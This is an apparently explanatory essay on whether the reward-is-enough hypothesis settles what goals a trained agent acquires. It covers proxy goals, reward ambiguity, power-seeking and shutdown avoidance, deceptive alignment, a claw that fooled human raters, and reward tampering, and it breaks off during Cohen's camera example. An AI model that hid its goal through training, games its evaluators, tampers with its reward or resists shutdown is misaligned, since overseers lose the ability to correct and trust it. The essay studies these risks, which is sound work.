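# Why reward being enough for intelligence does not settle which goals a trained agent acquires

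## What the reward-is-enough hypothesis claims

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, and a number called the reward measures how well it is doing. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) at DeepMind argued that reward may be all that general intelligence requires. They proposed that an agent that maximizes even a simple reward in a rich enough environment would have to perceive, plan, remember, use language and deal with others, because it could not get the reward otherwise.

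Since "Reward is enough" was published in 2021, much of the argument has been about whether its hypothesis is true. A separate question is what would follow if it were. An agent that becomes intelligent by maximizing reward will use its intelligence to pursue some goal. Whether the reward determines that goal depends on exactly what the paper claims, and stating the claim requires a few terms.

### Agent, environment, reward, return, policy

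Silver and colleagues divide the world into an agent, which makes decisions, and an environment, which is everything else, including the agent's own body if it has one. At each time step t, the agent receives an observation Oₜ and chooses an action Aₜ = α(Hₜ), where Hₜ is the history of observations and actions so far. The environment then produces the next observation, Oₜ₊₁ = ε(Hₜ, Aₜ, ηₜ), where ηₜ stands for chance. The reward Rₜ is a special observation, a single number that the agent receives at every step and that training uses to change the agent's behavior.

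An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* defines a policy as a function that assigns a probability to each possible action in each state. In current systems, the policy is often a neural network. The return is the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards discounted: R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ and so on, with γ a little below 1.

A program starts on square 1 of a strip of five squares, numbered from left to right, and moves one square left or right at each step. Reaching the berry on square 5 earns a reward of 1 and ends the run. Every other step earns 0. With γ = 0.9, the policy "always move right" reaches the berry on the fourth step, for a return of 0.9³, or about 0.73. A policy that moves left once along the way takes six steps, for a return of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Training that favors higher returns will therefore push the program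 toward always moving right.

We can't tell from the training runs whether the trained program is after the berry or the right-hand end of the strip, because the berry was always at that end. We can test this by putting the program on square 3 and the berry on square 1. If the program goes left, it is after the berry, and if it goes right, it is after the end of the strip.

An agent's goal content is what its behavior is directed at, as shown by what it pursues when candidate goals conflict. This definition concerns only behavior, so the program need not contain anything resembling a wish, or even a stored description of a berry. Each test separates only one pair of candidate goals. A program that goes left might be pursuing red things in general, and testing that would require a red pebble.

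In their formal scheme, Silver and colleagues use "goal" to mean part of the problem that someone sets for the agent. A reward measures progress toward that goal and is part of the environment. Goal content, by contrast, is a property that the agent acquires through training.

### The hypothesis and the conjecture

The hypothesis is that we can explain an agent's intelligence, along with abilities such as perception and language, as "subserving the maximisation of reward". On this view, an animal sees, remembers and plans because these abilities help it get more of whatever its reward is. AI researchers had usually given each ability its own objective, such as labelling objects correctly for perception or parsing sentences for language, and the separate abilities then had to be combined. Abilities that all serve one reward would already be integrated.

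Silver and colleagues hypothesize that abilities such as forming grammatical sentences will arise as by-products of maximizing some ordinary reward that has nothing to do with grammar. They distinguish this from the truism that a designer can always write a reward for exactly the behavior she wants, for instance one point per grammatical sentence.

"Reward is enough" makes much of its argument through examples. One is a squirrel whose reward might be satiation, the absence of hunger. To keep hunger down in a real forest, the squirrel needs perception to find good nuts, motor control to gather them, planning to choose where to cache them, memory to find them again, and some social intelligence to bluff other squirrels about where the caches are. Another is a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness, perhaps as judged by an occasional human inspection. It has to recognize utensils under clutter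 and glare, follow conversation well enough to predict the next mess, and encourage young children to make less mess.

The third example uses a deliberately trivial reward of +1 for each round pebble the agent collects. An agent that is very good at this would learn about tides and beaches, use vehicles, persuade people to help, quarry stone and shape it into new pebbles, and perhaps found a pebble-collecting corporation. Silver and colleagues chose this reward to show that the choice of reward may hardly affect whether intelligence appears. They also describe intelligence as often "orthogonal" to the goal.

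Each example relies on the same reasoning. If an agent cannot get much reward in an environment without a certain ability, then any agent that does get a lot of reward there has that ability. This inference is close to a tautology, but its premise could be false, because some crude trick might collect a simple reward in the natural world nearly as well. The examples make the premise plausible, but they are imagined cases. McGill University lecture slides on the paper, also titled *Reward is Enough*, present it as a thought experiment and add that most environments in reinforcement learning research are definitely not rich enough.

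None of this explains how to produce such an agent. The hypothesis defines a "good" agent as one that does well at maximizing cumulative reward, possibly using algorithms that nobody has discovered yet. The paper's second claim, which Silver and colleagues label a conjecture, is that powerful agents that learn by trial and error in complex environments "will in practice give rise to sophisticated expressions of intelligence". They cite systems such as AlphaZero, which learned Go and chess from wins and losses, and a robot arm that was rewarded only for successful grips and learned to separate objects and to grasp them again after a poor hold. They concede that these settings are far narrower than the ones animals face.

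The conjecture could be false even if the hypothesis is true. Perhaps any great pebble collector must be intelligent, but no feasible amount of practice produces one. Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the paper, made the same distinction in an interview, AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021). Stephen Hanson, a psychologist, asked him why the paper had so little about how an agent builds models of its world. Sutton replied that it could not include more because it is about the problem, not methods for solving it.

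### What the paper leaves out

Silver and colleagues focus on the problem an agent has to solve and the intelligence that any solution would show, rather than on the nature of the agent. They offer no theoretical guarantee of sample efficiency, or how much experience an agent needs before it behaves well. They think how fast and how far abilities emerge will depend on the particular environment, the learning algorithm and the inductive biases, which are a learner's built-in leanings toward some solutions over others. They grant that one can construct artificial environments in which learning fails. They leave how to maximize reward effectively to the rest of the field, as its central question.

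Setting the agent aside in this way is normal in reinforcement learning. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) complain that the field has a standard mathematical model of an environment but not of an agent, which tends to appear only as the means of delivering a solution. This is reasonable in a paper about abilities. It matters more for which goals an agent acquires, because the things that Silver and colleagues set aside (the learning algorithm, the biases, the particular environment) are the ones that might make one trained program go left for the berry and another go right.

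The reward-is-enough hypothesis is easy to confuse with the older reward hypothesis, and a footnote in the 2021 paper distinguishes them. The reward hypothesis holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a single reward signal. The reward-is-enough hypothesis is about which abilities come with maximizing any one such signal.

The older idea is now known to hold only under certain conditions. As Abel and colleagues report, Bowling and colleagues showed in 2023 that a reward function can capture a set of preferences over outcomes if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) lists them as completeness, transitivity, independence, continuity and temporal γ-indifference, which governs how preferences carry over from one time step to the next.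 Completeness alone rules out some goals, because it requires a preference or indifference between every two outcomes. If a person thinks that justice and happiness cannot be ranked against each other, no reward function can express that person's purpose.

This does little to weaken the reward-is-enough hypothesis, which requires only that some rewards produce intelligence, not that every goal have a reward. Even if the reward hypothesis were completely true, so that a designer could always write her goal down as a reward, an agent trained on that reward might not end up with her goal.

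### Three questions to keep apart

Suppose a company wants to train the pebble collector. It might ask whether a capable maximizer exists, meaning a policy that gathers round pebbles on an industrial scale and has all the abilities this takes. The reward-is-enough hypothesis bears on this question. A "yes" means that such a policy exists, which can be true even if no training run would ever arrive at it.

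The company will also want to know whether training finds that policy with the data and computation it can afford. This property is called learnability, and the conjecture assumes it without proof.

Neither the hypothesis nor the conjecture addresses which goal a trained agent pursues. Suppose an agent is rewarded for collecting round pebbles, and every round pebble in training is also grey. The agent may have learned to collect round pebbles, to collect grey ones, or to do whatever makes its reward counter go up. Giving it a choice between a white round pebble and a grey square one would begin to show which.

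Silver and colleagues claim in their 2021 paper that an observer can understand a squirrel's behavior as maximizing a reward for minimizing hunger. They write that the squirrel's abilities serve "a singular goal of hunger minimisation", which is easy to misread as a claim about what the squirrel wants. An observer could also have described the program on the strip as maximizing its reward throughout training, whichever of the two goals it had.

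### Two published criticisms

In a 2021 reply to the paper in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, Herbert Roitblat called its thesis so vague as to be almost meaningless. By his reading, Silver and colleagues define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measure success at goals by reward, and then explain intelligence by the maximization of reward. He compares this to the bachelor in Molière's *The Imaginary Invalid* who says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing virtue. He also argues that reward can only select among actions that are already available, and that human designers supply those, as they supplied AlphaZero with the rules and a way to search through moves.

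Sutton lent some support to the charge of circularity when he told Hanson that anything with a general computational ability to maximize reward is intelligent "almost by definition". But the hypothesis also claims that maximizing a reward for pebbles requires language and social skill, which could be false. Roitblat's objection that the hypothesis is hard to test has more recent support. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) credits the definition of intelligence as reward maximization with simplicity and a good record in AI research, but finds that rewards are hard to define precisely in practice, and that appealing instead to rewards internal to the agent makes the definition hard to test.

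The other criticism is about the word "single". In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) argue that intelligent agents have to balance several objectives, and that a single number cannot always represent them. For example, suppose a self-driving car has three possible policies. The first scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, the second scores 0 and 10, and the third scores 4 on both. Many people would want the third. But if the reward is a weighted average of the two scores, the third policy always gets 4, while at least one of the others always gets 5 or more, so no weighting selects the third. A designer could solve this case by setting the reward to the lower of the two scores. However, Vamplew and colleagues note that no single number can represent a strict order of priority, in which no gain in speed makes up for any loss of safety.

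They would instead give the agent a list of rewards, one for each objective. They accept that a single reward could produce some of the abilities in question, including learning and imitation, and that the practical convenience of several rewards does not count against a theoretical hypothesis. Sutton told AIhub that he would keep the single-number reward as his "null hypothesis" for as long as he could.

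Neither criticism addresses which goals an agent acquires. Roitblat questions whether reward explains where abilities come from, and we could settle that question without learning which way the program on the strip will turn. Vamplew and colleagues focus on what a designer can write into the reward. If the program had two rewards, one for the berry and one for speed, always moving right would still earn the most of both, so its goal would be as uncertain as before.

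"Reward is Enough" also discusses safety, describing its pebble collector as strikingly similar to the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent agent told to make paperclips enslaves humanity and uses up every available resource. That concern is about an agent that faithfully pursues what its reward measures. The paper comes closer to the question of which goals an agent acquires when it notes that animals need not store any explicit representation of reproduction as a goal, even though evolution selected them for it.

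## Why an existence claim leaves the agent's goal open

Silver and colleagues say that intelligence is often orthogonal to the goal, meaning that many different rewards may produce similar abilities. They write that the path to general intelligence may be "quite robust to the choice of reward signal". In their examples, the abilities that keep a squirrel from going hungry would also help it live long, avoid pain or have many offspring. A kitchen robot might learn to handle dishes whether its reward was based on cleanliness, healthy eating or the user's praise.

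This robustness should make intelligent agents easier to build. It also makes an agent's intelligence poor evidence of its goal, because an agent with a different goal would have needed the same abilities.

Suppose a company rewards an agent for collecting round pebbles, and training goes as well as Silver and colleagues could hope. The company still can't conclude that the agent's goal is round pebbles:

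1. Some policy earns a very high return from round pebbles in a rich environment, and every policy that does so has perception, planning, language and the other abilities. (This is the reward-is-enough hypothesis, applied to pebbles.)
2. Training on this reward produces one of these policies. (This is the conjecture.)
3. Several policies earn a very high return in training but pursue different things in situations that training did not include.
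4. Premises 1 and 2 do not settle which of these policies training produces.
5. Therefore, premises 1 and 2 can both be true of an agent that pursues something other than round pebbles.

The hypothesis makes a claim about every high-scoring policy, but only about its abilities. To learn the agent's goal, the company would also need to know that every high-scoring policy pursues round pebbles wherever the agent is placed. The claim about abilities is plausible because an agent without them would lose reward during training. The claim about goals lacks this support because, if training contains no white pebbles, what the agent would do with one has no effect on its return.

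Premise 3 is the most open to challenge. It would be false if training covered every situation the agent could ever meet. How close richer environments can come to that depends on the environments, not on the hypothesis.

### Abilities as evidence

Bayes' rule shows how little the abilities reveal. Suppose an engineer is considering two goals the agent might have. One is the intended goal, round pebbles. The other is grey pebbles, which is a proxy goal, meaning that it calls for nearly the same behavior as the intended goal in training but for different behavior in some new situations. Before watching the agent, she thinks round is three times as likely as grey. After seeing some evidence, she should update her odds as follows:

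odds after = odds before × P(evidence if round) / P(evidence if grey)

She then learns that the agent is capable enough to run a quarry. If an agent that pursues round pebbles and one that pursues grey pebbles would each have a 90% chance of acquiring this ability, her odds on its goal remain 3 × 0.9/0.9 = 3.

A direct test would be much more informative. She offers the agent a white round pebble and a grey square one, and it takes the white one. If an agent that pursues round pebbles would do this 95% of the time and one that pursues grey pebbles 5% of the time, her odds that the agent pursues round pebbles rise from 3 to 3 × 19 = 57, a probability of about 98%.

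The example assumed that both figures were 90%, but they could differ. Silver and colleagues expect different rewards in different environments to produce distinct forms of intelligence, such as echolocation in bats. Similarly, 90% of round-pebble agents might learn to grind stones into shape, but only 60% of grey-pebble agents. Seeing an agent grind stones would then raise the odds that its goal is round pebbles from 3:1 to 4.5:1, or from 75% to about 82%. An ability is therefore stronger evidence about an agent's goal when the candidate goals differ more in how much they require it. The general abilities that the hypothesis is about are the least useful evidence, because nearly every goal requires them.

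Greater capability does not obviously help either. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) argue in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that a highly capable model may understand exactly what its developers wanted but does not choose its own goals. The training algorithm selects for low training error and for whatever its built-in biases favor, such as simplicity, so a desirable goal has an advantage only if it does well on both counts.

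### Four goals that fit the same training record

Suppose again that in training all round pebbles, and only those, are grey. The agent now carries its pebbles to a depot, which adds 1 to the agent's reward counter and gives it a liter of fuel for each round pebble. An agent could therefore pursue round pebbles, grey pebbles, fuel or points on the counter, and in each case collect the same pebbles and earn the same return.

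The last three columns of the table describe tests that training never included. In each test, the agent can take only one of the two things offered, and the run ends as soon as the depot has processed the one it takes.

| What the agent pursues | Every training episode | White round pebble or grey square pebble? | Grey round pebble or free five-liter can of fuel? | Grey round pebble or button that adds 5 to the counter? |
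|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round pebbles | Collects the grey round pebbles | White round | Pebble | Pebble |
| Grey pebbles | Collects the grey round pebbles | Grey square | Pebble | Pebble |
| Fuel | Collects the grey round pebbles | White round | Can | Pebble |
| A high counter | Collects the grey round pebbles | White round | Pebble | Button |

The three tests separate these four goals, but other goals are possible. An agent might pursue only pebbles that are both round and grey, in which case it would pursue neither pebble in the color test. The tests also depend on the run ending after the choice. If it had a week of work ahead, an agent that pursues round pebbles might well take the can, because the fuel would get it to a better beach.

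Even if training does include a few white pebbles, a high score may not exclude the grey goal. The argument above allowed training to find a policy with a very high return, which need not be the best one. As Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, practitioners often use reinforcement learning algorithms that come with no guarantee of finding the best policy. What the company can hope for is a policy whose expected return J(π) falls short of the best possible return J* by no more than some margin ε:

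J(π) ≥ J* − ε

Suppose 10 of every 1,000 round pebbles in training are white. Each white pebble is a distinguishing situation, where pursuing the proxy goal scores worse than pursuing the intended goal. An agent that pursues grey pebbles ignores the white ones and scores 990 out of 1,000, so it passes if the company accepts any score above 980. In general, if distinguishing situations make up a fraction p of training and each lowers the proxy goal's score by c, the proxy loses about p × c on average. The score rules out the proxy only if that loss is larger than the margin the company allows below a perfect score. Further training might still remove the preference for grey, depending on the learning algorithm, because the agent loses a little reward for every white pebble it leaves on the beach.

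### Inferring a reward from behavior

The engineer might instead look for the goal in everything the agent does. Her problem would then closely resemble inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes behavior and tries to recover the reward that the behavior maximizes. Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), characterized all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. They identified degeneracy as a key issue, meaning that many different rewards can make the same policy optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the extreme case of a reward that is zero everywhere. Every policy is optimal for that reward, so it "explains" any behavior.

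More data of the same kind does not solve this. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that the reward remains unidentifiable even with perfect information about optimal behavior. Skalse and colleagues worked out how much ambiguity remains with infinite data. If an agent always acts optimally and its whole policy is known, the reward is fixed only up to changes that leave the same actions optimal in every state. An observer who sees only the agent's runs knows even less, because the reward can be almost anything in states the agent never visits, as long as those states aren't so rewarding that the agent should have gone there. On the five-square strip, a reward for reaching the berry and a reward for reaching the right-hand end fit the training runs equally well, because they differ only in states that never occurred.

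The ambiguity can matter even when the agent's new surroundings look familiar. Suppose pulling a lever drops a round pebble half the time and a square one half the time. A reward of 1 for either pebble averages 1 per pull, and so does a reward of 2 for round and 0 for square, so the agent has the same reason to pull under both. If the machine later drops only square pebbles, a pull is worth 1 under the first reward and 0 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this for rewards that depend on the state an action leads to. When an action has different effects in the new environment, a large class of data sources leaves the inferred reward for that action essentially unconstrained. They add that if the agent can reach very different states in the two environments, the inferred reward will depend mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias.

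Imperfect behavior can reveal more about an agent's goal than perfect behavior. If an agent makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, the frequency of each mistake indicates how much the agent stood to lose. Skalse and colleagues show that such an agent leaves less ambiguity about its goal than an optimal one, provided that the observer knows exactly how its mistakes depend on the stakes. Cao and colleagues also find a way to overcome this ambiguity for agents whose objective includes a bonus for randomness.

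All of these results are about an observer who infers a reward from behavior. They apply directly to the engineer, who has only the agent's behavior to go on. Training instead produces behavior from a reward, but the results apply to it by analogy, since rewards also cannot distinguish between two policies that act alike in every situation that training includes. This ambiguity doesn't matter if every candidate goal leads to the same outcome in use, as Skalse and colleagues stress. For example, a pebble collector that will only work on beaches where the round pebbles are the grey ones can safely pursue either roundness or greyness.

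One kind of ambiguity arises because agents that pursue a goal also pursue the means to it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes an AI assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables, the assistant should cook more of them, but if she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream. When the engineer sees the pebble collector stockpile fuel, she likewise has to work out whether fuel is its goal or a means to something else.

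Marklund and colleagues show how badly a small confusion between means and ends can hurt an agent's performance. Their example is a world with three states: a waiting state worth 0 per step, a stepping stone worth −1, and a goal state worth a large amount M. At each step in the waiting state, the agent has only a small chance of moving to the stepping stone. From there it can continue to the goal, which sends it back to waiting, or stay where it is.

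If M is 20 and the chance of moving on is 1 in 100, a full cycle takes about 102 steps and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or roughly 0.19 per step. Suppose the assistant has learned a slightly wrong reward that values the stepping stone at +1, because people seem keen to get there. Under that reward, staying on the stepping stone earns 1 per step and cycling earns only about 0.21. An assistant that maximizes the wrong reward will therefore stay there forever and earn −1 per step under the true reward, which is the worst possible result in this world.

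Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of confusion, however slight, has this effect if M is large enough and the chance of moving on is small enough. Their theorem covers only this example, though they expect similar problems wherever the goal is hard to revisit and a stepping stone is easy to stay on. Their paper is about AI systems that learn a human's goals, so the result applies to an agent's own goals only by analogy. If the analogy holds, a pebble collector that came to value fuel even a little for its own sake might guard its fuel and collect no pebbles.

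An experimenter can test whether an agent pursues something only as a means by removing the need for it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) did this with a language model moving through a grid. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the door was removed, the agent still picked up the now useless key in 17% of runs. In another grid with two paths, it favored the one with a useless key on it and picked up the key 67.3% of the time. The agent picks up a key automatically by stepping on its square, so some of the pickups in the first grid may have been accidental. The preference for the path with the key is harder to explain that way. No one could have told from the agent's perfect record with the locked door whether it was drawn to the key itself.

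### How the hypothesis does constrain alignment

A high score does narrow down the agent's possible goals. It rules out every goal that would have lowered the agent's reward by more than the margin ε if the agent had acted on it in training, and in a rich environment that is a great many goals. A pebble collector that pursued square pebbles, or peace and quiet, would have scored terribly. Ngo and colleagues use this to predict what agents will learn. Their main rule is that, other things being equal, an agent is more likely to learn a goal the more consistently that goal correlates with reward. By that rule, the serious alternatives to round pebbles are things like grey pebbles and fuel.

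This rules out some goals, but those that remain need not be good. Ngo and colleagues point out that many real tasks require resources, so training on a wide range of tasks could consistently reinforce a goal of acquiring them. High reward also rules out goals only if the agent acts on its goals during training. An agent that knows it is in training, and plans beyond the end of it, could collect pebbles for the sake of a completely unrelated goal, because a high score would make people more likely to deploy it and make training less likely to change its goal. Ngo and colleagues call this deceptive alignment. Such an agent could still have peace and quiet as its goal, because it would not act on that goal until later.

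A more hopeful argument is that if many different rewards can produce general intelligence, designers can choose among them for safety without giving up capability, rather than accept the dangers of the only one that works. The company, for example, could stop rewarding its agent for the number of round pebbles it collects and instead reward it for carrying out pebble-collecting plans that the neighbors have approved. Silver and colleagues mention that a reward can come from human feedback, which would allow for goals as fuzzy as "I'll know it when I see it".

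If the hypothesis is true, many rewards can produce intelligence, so designers cannot justify a dangerous reward by saying that intelligence requires it. But the safest rewards may not be among those that work. In the pebble example, there is always another pebble to collect, so new abilities keep earning the agent more reward. An agent rewarded only for its first ten pebbles could earn the maximum with a bucket and little intelligence. Designers who want both safety and intelligence need a reward that requires intelligence without encouraging extreme behavior, and the hypothesis does not guarantee that one exists.

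Rewards based on human judgment also have problems. Ngo and colleagues recount a 2017 case in which people rewarded a simulated claw for grasping a ball. The claw learned to hover between the camera and the ball, so that it appeared to be grasping the ball.

Even a perfectly safe reward would leave open which goal the agent acquires, because the company would be choosing only what to reward. For an agent trained on neighbors' approval, a table like the pebble table could list approval, smiling neighbors and neighbors who never find out as possible goals.

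### Subgoals that most rewards share

The strongest constraint may come from the means that different goals share. If nearly all goals call for the same means, we can predict part of an agent's behavior without knowing its goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this idea the instrumental convergence thesis. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a formal version of it in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

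Consider an agent that starts at a junction and cares only about where it ends up. Going left takes it to A, where it stays forever, while going right takes it to a fork where it can choose B or C and stay there. Suppose the three end states are worth 10, 5 and 0, in some order. Of the six possible orders, going left is best in the two where A is worth 10, and going right is best in the other four. So going right is the better bet even if we don't know the agent's reward.

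In the theorems, "most" refers to a count over all the ways of shuffling a reward's numbers among the states. The count compares how many of the shuffled rewards favor each action. When the options on the right include a copy of the options on the left, at least as many shuffles favor right as favor left. If the right also has a useful extra option, more shuffles favor right for at least some rewards.

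Turner and colleagues define the power of a state roughly as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many rewards. If the value of each end state is drawn at random between 0 and 1, an agent stuck at A can expect 1/2. An agent at the fork can take the better of two draws, which averages 2/3, so going right also gives the agent more power.

An agent that has been shut down has one option, while a running agent usually has many. Turner and colleagues prove that, for most rewards, policies that maximize long-run average reward tend not to end up in any one particular resting state, including shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, avoiding ghosts is best for most rewards over the game's states, even though most of those rewards look nothing like the game's real score.

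If these results apply to trained agents, the company can predict that its pebble collector will tend to acquire fuel and avoid being switched off, whether it pursues round pebbles or grey ones, and that these tendencies would make it harder to align.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems cover only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, while most real tasks are only partly observable and learned policies are rarely optimal. The environment must also have the right symmetries, and Turner and colleagues give an example in which seeking power is a detour for most rewards. Counting shuffles treats every shuffled reward as equally important, but designers usually try to write a good reward rather than pick one at random. Even so, Turner and colleagues suspect that it may be hard to find a reward that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.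 The paper also leaves open when an agent that seeks power would take it away from others.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022) later removed the need for optimality in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They require only that a decision procedure be retargetable, which roughly means that changing some setting can redirect its choice from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger. One of their examples, which doesn't involve rewards, reads a number from 1 to 6 and picks A if the number is 1 and B otherwise, so five of the six settings lead to B. Their counterexample is a "stubborn" procedure that picks A whatever the setting.

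For the pebble collector, the setting would be the reward the company chose. If changing that reward reliably changes what the trained agent pursues, the tendency toward power applies across possible rewards. If something else in training largely fixes the agent's goal, the agent is more like the stubborn procedure, and counting how many rewards favor power will not predict what it does.

Shared subgoals also make the goal harder to identify. If agents that pursue round pebbles, grey pebbles or a high counter would all stockpile fuel, then seeing an agent stockpile fuel doesn't help the engineer work out which of those goals it has. To narrow them down, she would still have to run a test, such as offering it a white pebble.

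## How reward changes an agent, and whether the agent comes to want reward

If someone offers the trained pebble collector a button that raises its counter, what it does will depend on how reward has changed its network. A high counter can seem its most likely goal, because training maximizes the counter, and some definitions assume this goal. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* treats reward as a signal of how good the agent's situation is, and takes the agent's goal to be "simply to maximise the amount of reward it receives". We can't predict what a trained network will do from a definition like this.

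### One policy-gradient update

Policy-gradient methods are a family of training algorithms that directly adjust how likely a policy is to take each action. The simplest is REINFORCE. Developers of language models often use a more cautious relative called PPO. A single REINFORCE update works like this:

1. The policy gives each available action a probability, and the program picks an action at random according to those probabilities.
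2. The program carries out the action and adds up the rewards that follow, which gives the return G.
3. The training algorithm compares G with a baseline b, such as the average return so far.
4. If G is above b, the algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make that action more likely in similar situations. If G is below b, it makes the action less likely.

In symbols, θ stands for the weights, π(a) for the probability of the chosen action a, and λ for the size of the step:

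θ ← θ + λ (G − b) ∇ log π(a)

The last term, the gradient, is the direction in which to change the weights so that the action's probability rises fastest.

Suppose a pebble collector comes to a grey round pebble. It can pick the pebble up, for a return of 1, or walk past, for a return of 0. Its policy has a single weight θ, and it picks the pebble up with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which is 50% when θ is 0. In this example, b is 0.5 and λ is 1.

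- If the agent picks up the pebble, the gradient is 1 − p = 0.5, so θ changes by (1 − 0.5) × 0.5 = +0.25.
- If the agent walks past, the gradient is −p = −0.5, so θ changes by (0 − 0.5) × (−0.5) = +0.25.

Either way, the probability of picking up the next such pebble rises from 50% to about 56%. After many updates it will be close to 100%.

The return enters this calculation only as a multiplier, which the training algorithm uses to update the policy. The policy takes in an observation and outputs probabilities, and the update does not require it to receive the reward as an input, predict it, or represent it. After training ends, the policy continues to pick up pebbles even though the return is no longer used.

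A slightly larger policy shows which parts of a network are changed by reward. Suppose the policy scores each option by adding up weights for the features it detects, with one weight for roundness and one for greyness, both starting at 0. The gradient for each weight is (1 − p) times the strength of its feature. A grey round pebble has both features at strength 1, so one successful pickup raises both weights by 0.25. The policy now gives a white round pebble and a grey square one the same score of 0.25, though different starting weights would have led to different scores.

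A third feature could be the number of points the network predicts an option will add to the counter. If the network makes this prediction, the feature is 1 for the pebble, and its weight also rises by 0.25. Otherwise, the feature is 0 and its weight stays at 0.

After that single update, the policy that predicts the counter gives another grey round pebble a score of 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75. It gives a button that adds 5 points to the counter a score of 5 × 0.25 = 1.25, so it favors the button. The policy without the prediction gives the button 0 and favors the pebble, even though both policies took the same action and received the same reward. Real networks learn their features as well as their weights, so further training could build a prediction of the counter where none existed.

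### Turner's case against reward as the goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues from this kind of update that reinforcement learning is not guaranteed by definition to produce "reward optimizers", and probably will not produce them in practice either. He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses the reward when it can either get the reward or complete the task, but not both. This definition, like that of goal content, refers only to behavior.

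Turner asks the reader to imagine a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. The button press strengthens whatever computations led the robot to do so, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. Later, the robot becomes clever enough to understand the button. Turner argues that it still has no reason to seize the button, because it did not make its earlier decisions in order to get the button pressed, so training strengthened its computations about trash rather than any about buttons. In the example with three weights, this robot corresponds to the policy whose third feature is 0.

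Turner argues that selecting for agents that get a lot of reward need not produce agents that seek reward. By the same reasoning, people should make passing on their genes their overriding aim, because evolution selected them for it, and most people do not. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as collecting grey pebbles.

Some theorems in reinforcement learning guarantee that an algorithm will eventually find the best policy for a given reward, and that policy would press any button that gave enough reward. Turner answers that these theorems have conditions that the real world does not meet. For example, an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. He adds that an agent that already pursues trash disposal and understands how training works would have a reason to avoid the button. Pressing it would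 train the agent to pursue button presses instead, and less trash would end up in the can.

This last argument works only if the agent acquires the goal of disposing of trash before any interest in reward. Turner expected that order in 2022. He also expected intelligent agents to have some weaker, secondary attraction to reward, and he granted that he could not rule out agents that value it strongly. In September 2023 he added a note that the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO. Model-free methods adjust the policy from experience without using a model to predict what each action will lead to.

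The update formula shows that reward is not by definition an agent's goal. It gives much less support to Turner's prediction, because once a network can predict its reward, training can strengthen that prediction's influence on its actions as readily as any other influence. An update can also strengthen bad reasoning that happened to precede a good answer, which may be how a model can learn to cheat even when training rewards only correct outcomes.

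### Planners and learned reward-seekers

Some agents do use reward to make decisions. A planner with a model of its environment can predict the return from many courses of action and take the one with the highest prediction. AlphaZero does something similar when it looks ahead for the moves most likely to lead to a win. Turner accepts that AIXI, an idealized planner that considers every computable environment, would seek reward, and would take control of its reward signal if it could. He doubts that real training leads to anything like AIXI.

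In forum discussions of his essay, critics replied that his argument covers only a narrow and largely obsolete class of agents. One of them argued that even model-free training can produce a policy that pursues reward, and gave an example with two options, which we can picture as levers. A simple network with no memory and no inputs trains on a game where the left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives 0, and it learns to pull left. If training stops and the rewards are then swapped, the network will go on pulling left forever, because it learned an action and does not have reward as its goal in any useful sense.

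The critic then considered a network that has a memory and receives its past rewards as inputs. REINFORCE trains this network too, on games in which the rewarded lever sometimes changes. After training, the experimenter freezes the weights and swaps the levers. The network pulls the wrong lever a few times, gets no reward, and switches to the right one. Because its weights are frozen, the training algorithm cannot have corrected it. The network has itself learned a procedure for finding reward, although the algorithm that trained it does no planning.

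Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) prove in *General agents need world models* that any agent able to generalize to multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that this model can be extracted from its policy. The result fits the reward-is-enough hypothesis well, since prediction is an ability that a rich environment should require. It also means that Turner's restriction to model-free methods may exclude many of the agents that matter most, because capable agents will probably learn such a model even when a model-free algorithm trains them.

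However, a world model, like other general abilities, does not determine the agent's goal. The network with a memory is closer to a reward-seeker, because it uses each reward of 1 or 0 as evidence about which lever to pull. We cannot tell from its behavior whether it would still pull levers if it could write the 1s itself.

### The signal and what it measures

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that a sufficiently advanced agent might well set its own reward to 1. They analyze an idealized agent that learns about its goal from what it observes. In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument by imagining a magic box that always accurately displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number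 from the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward.

The agent has to work out what its reward depends on, and two hypotheses fit everything it has seen:

- **The box hypothesis:** reward equals the number on the box.
- **The camera hypothesis:** reward equals the number that the camera sees.

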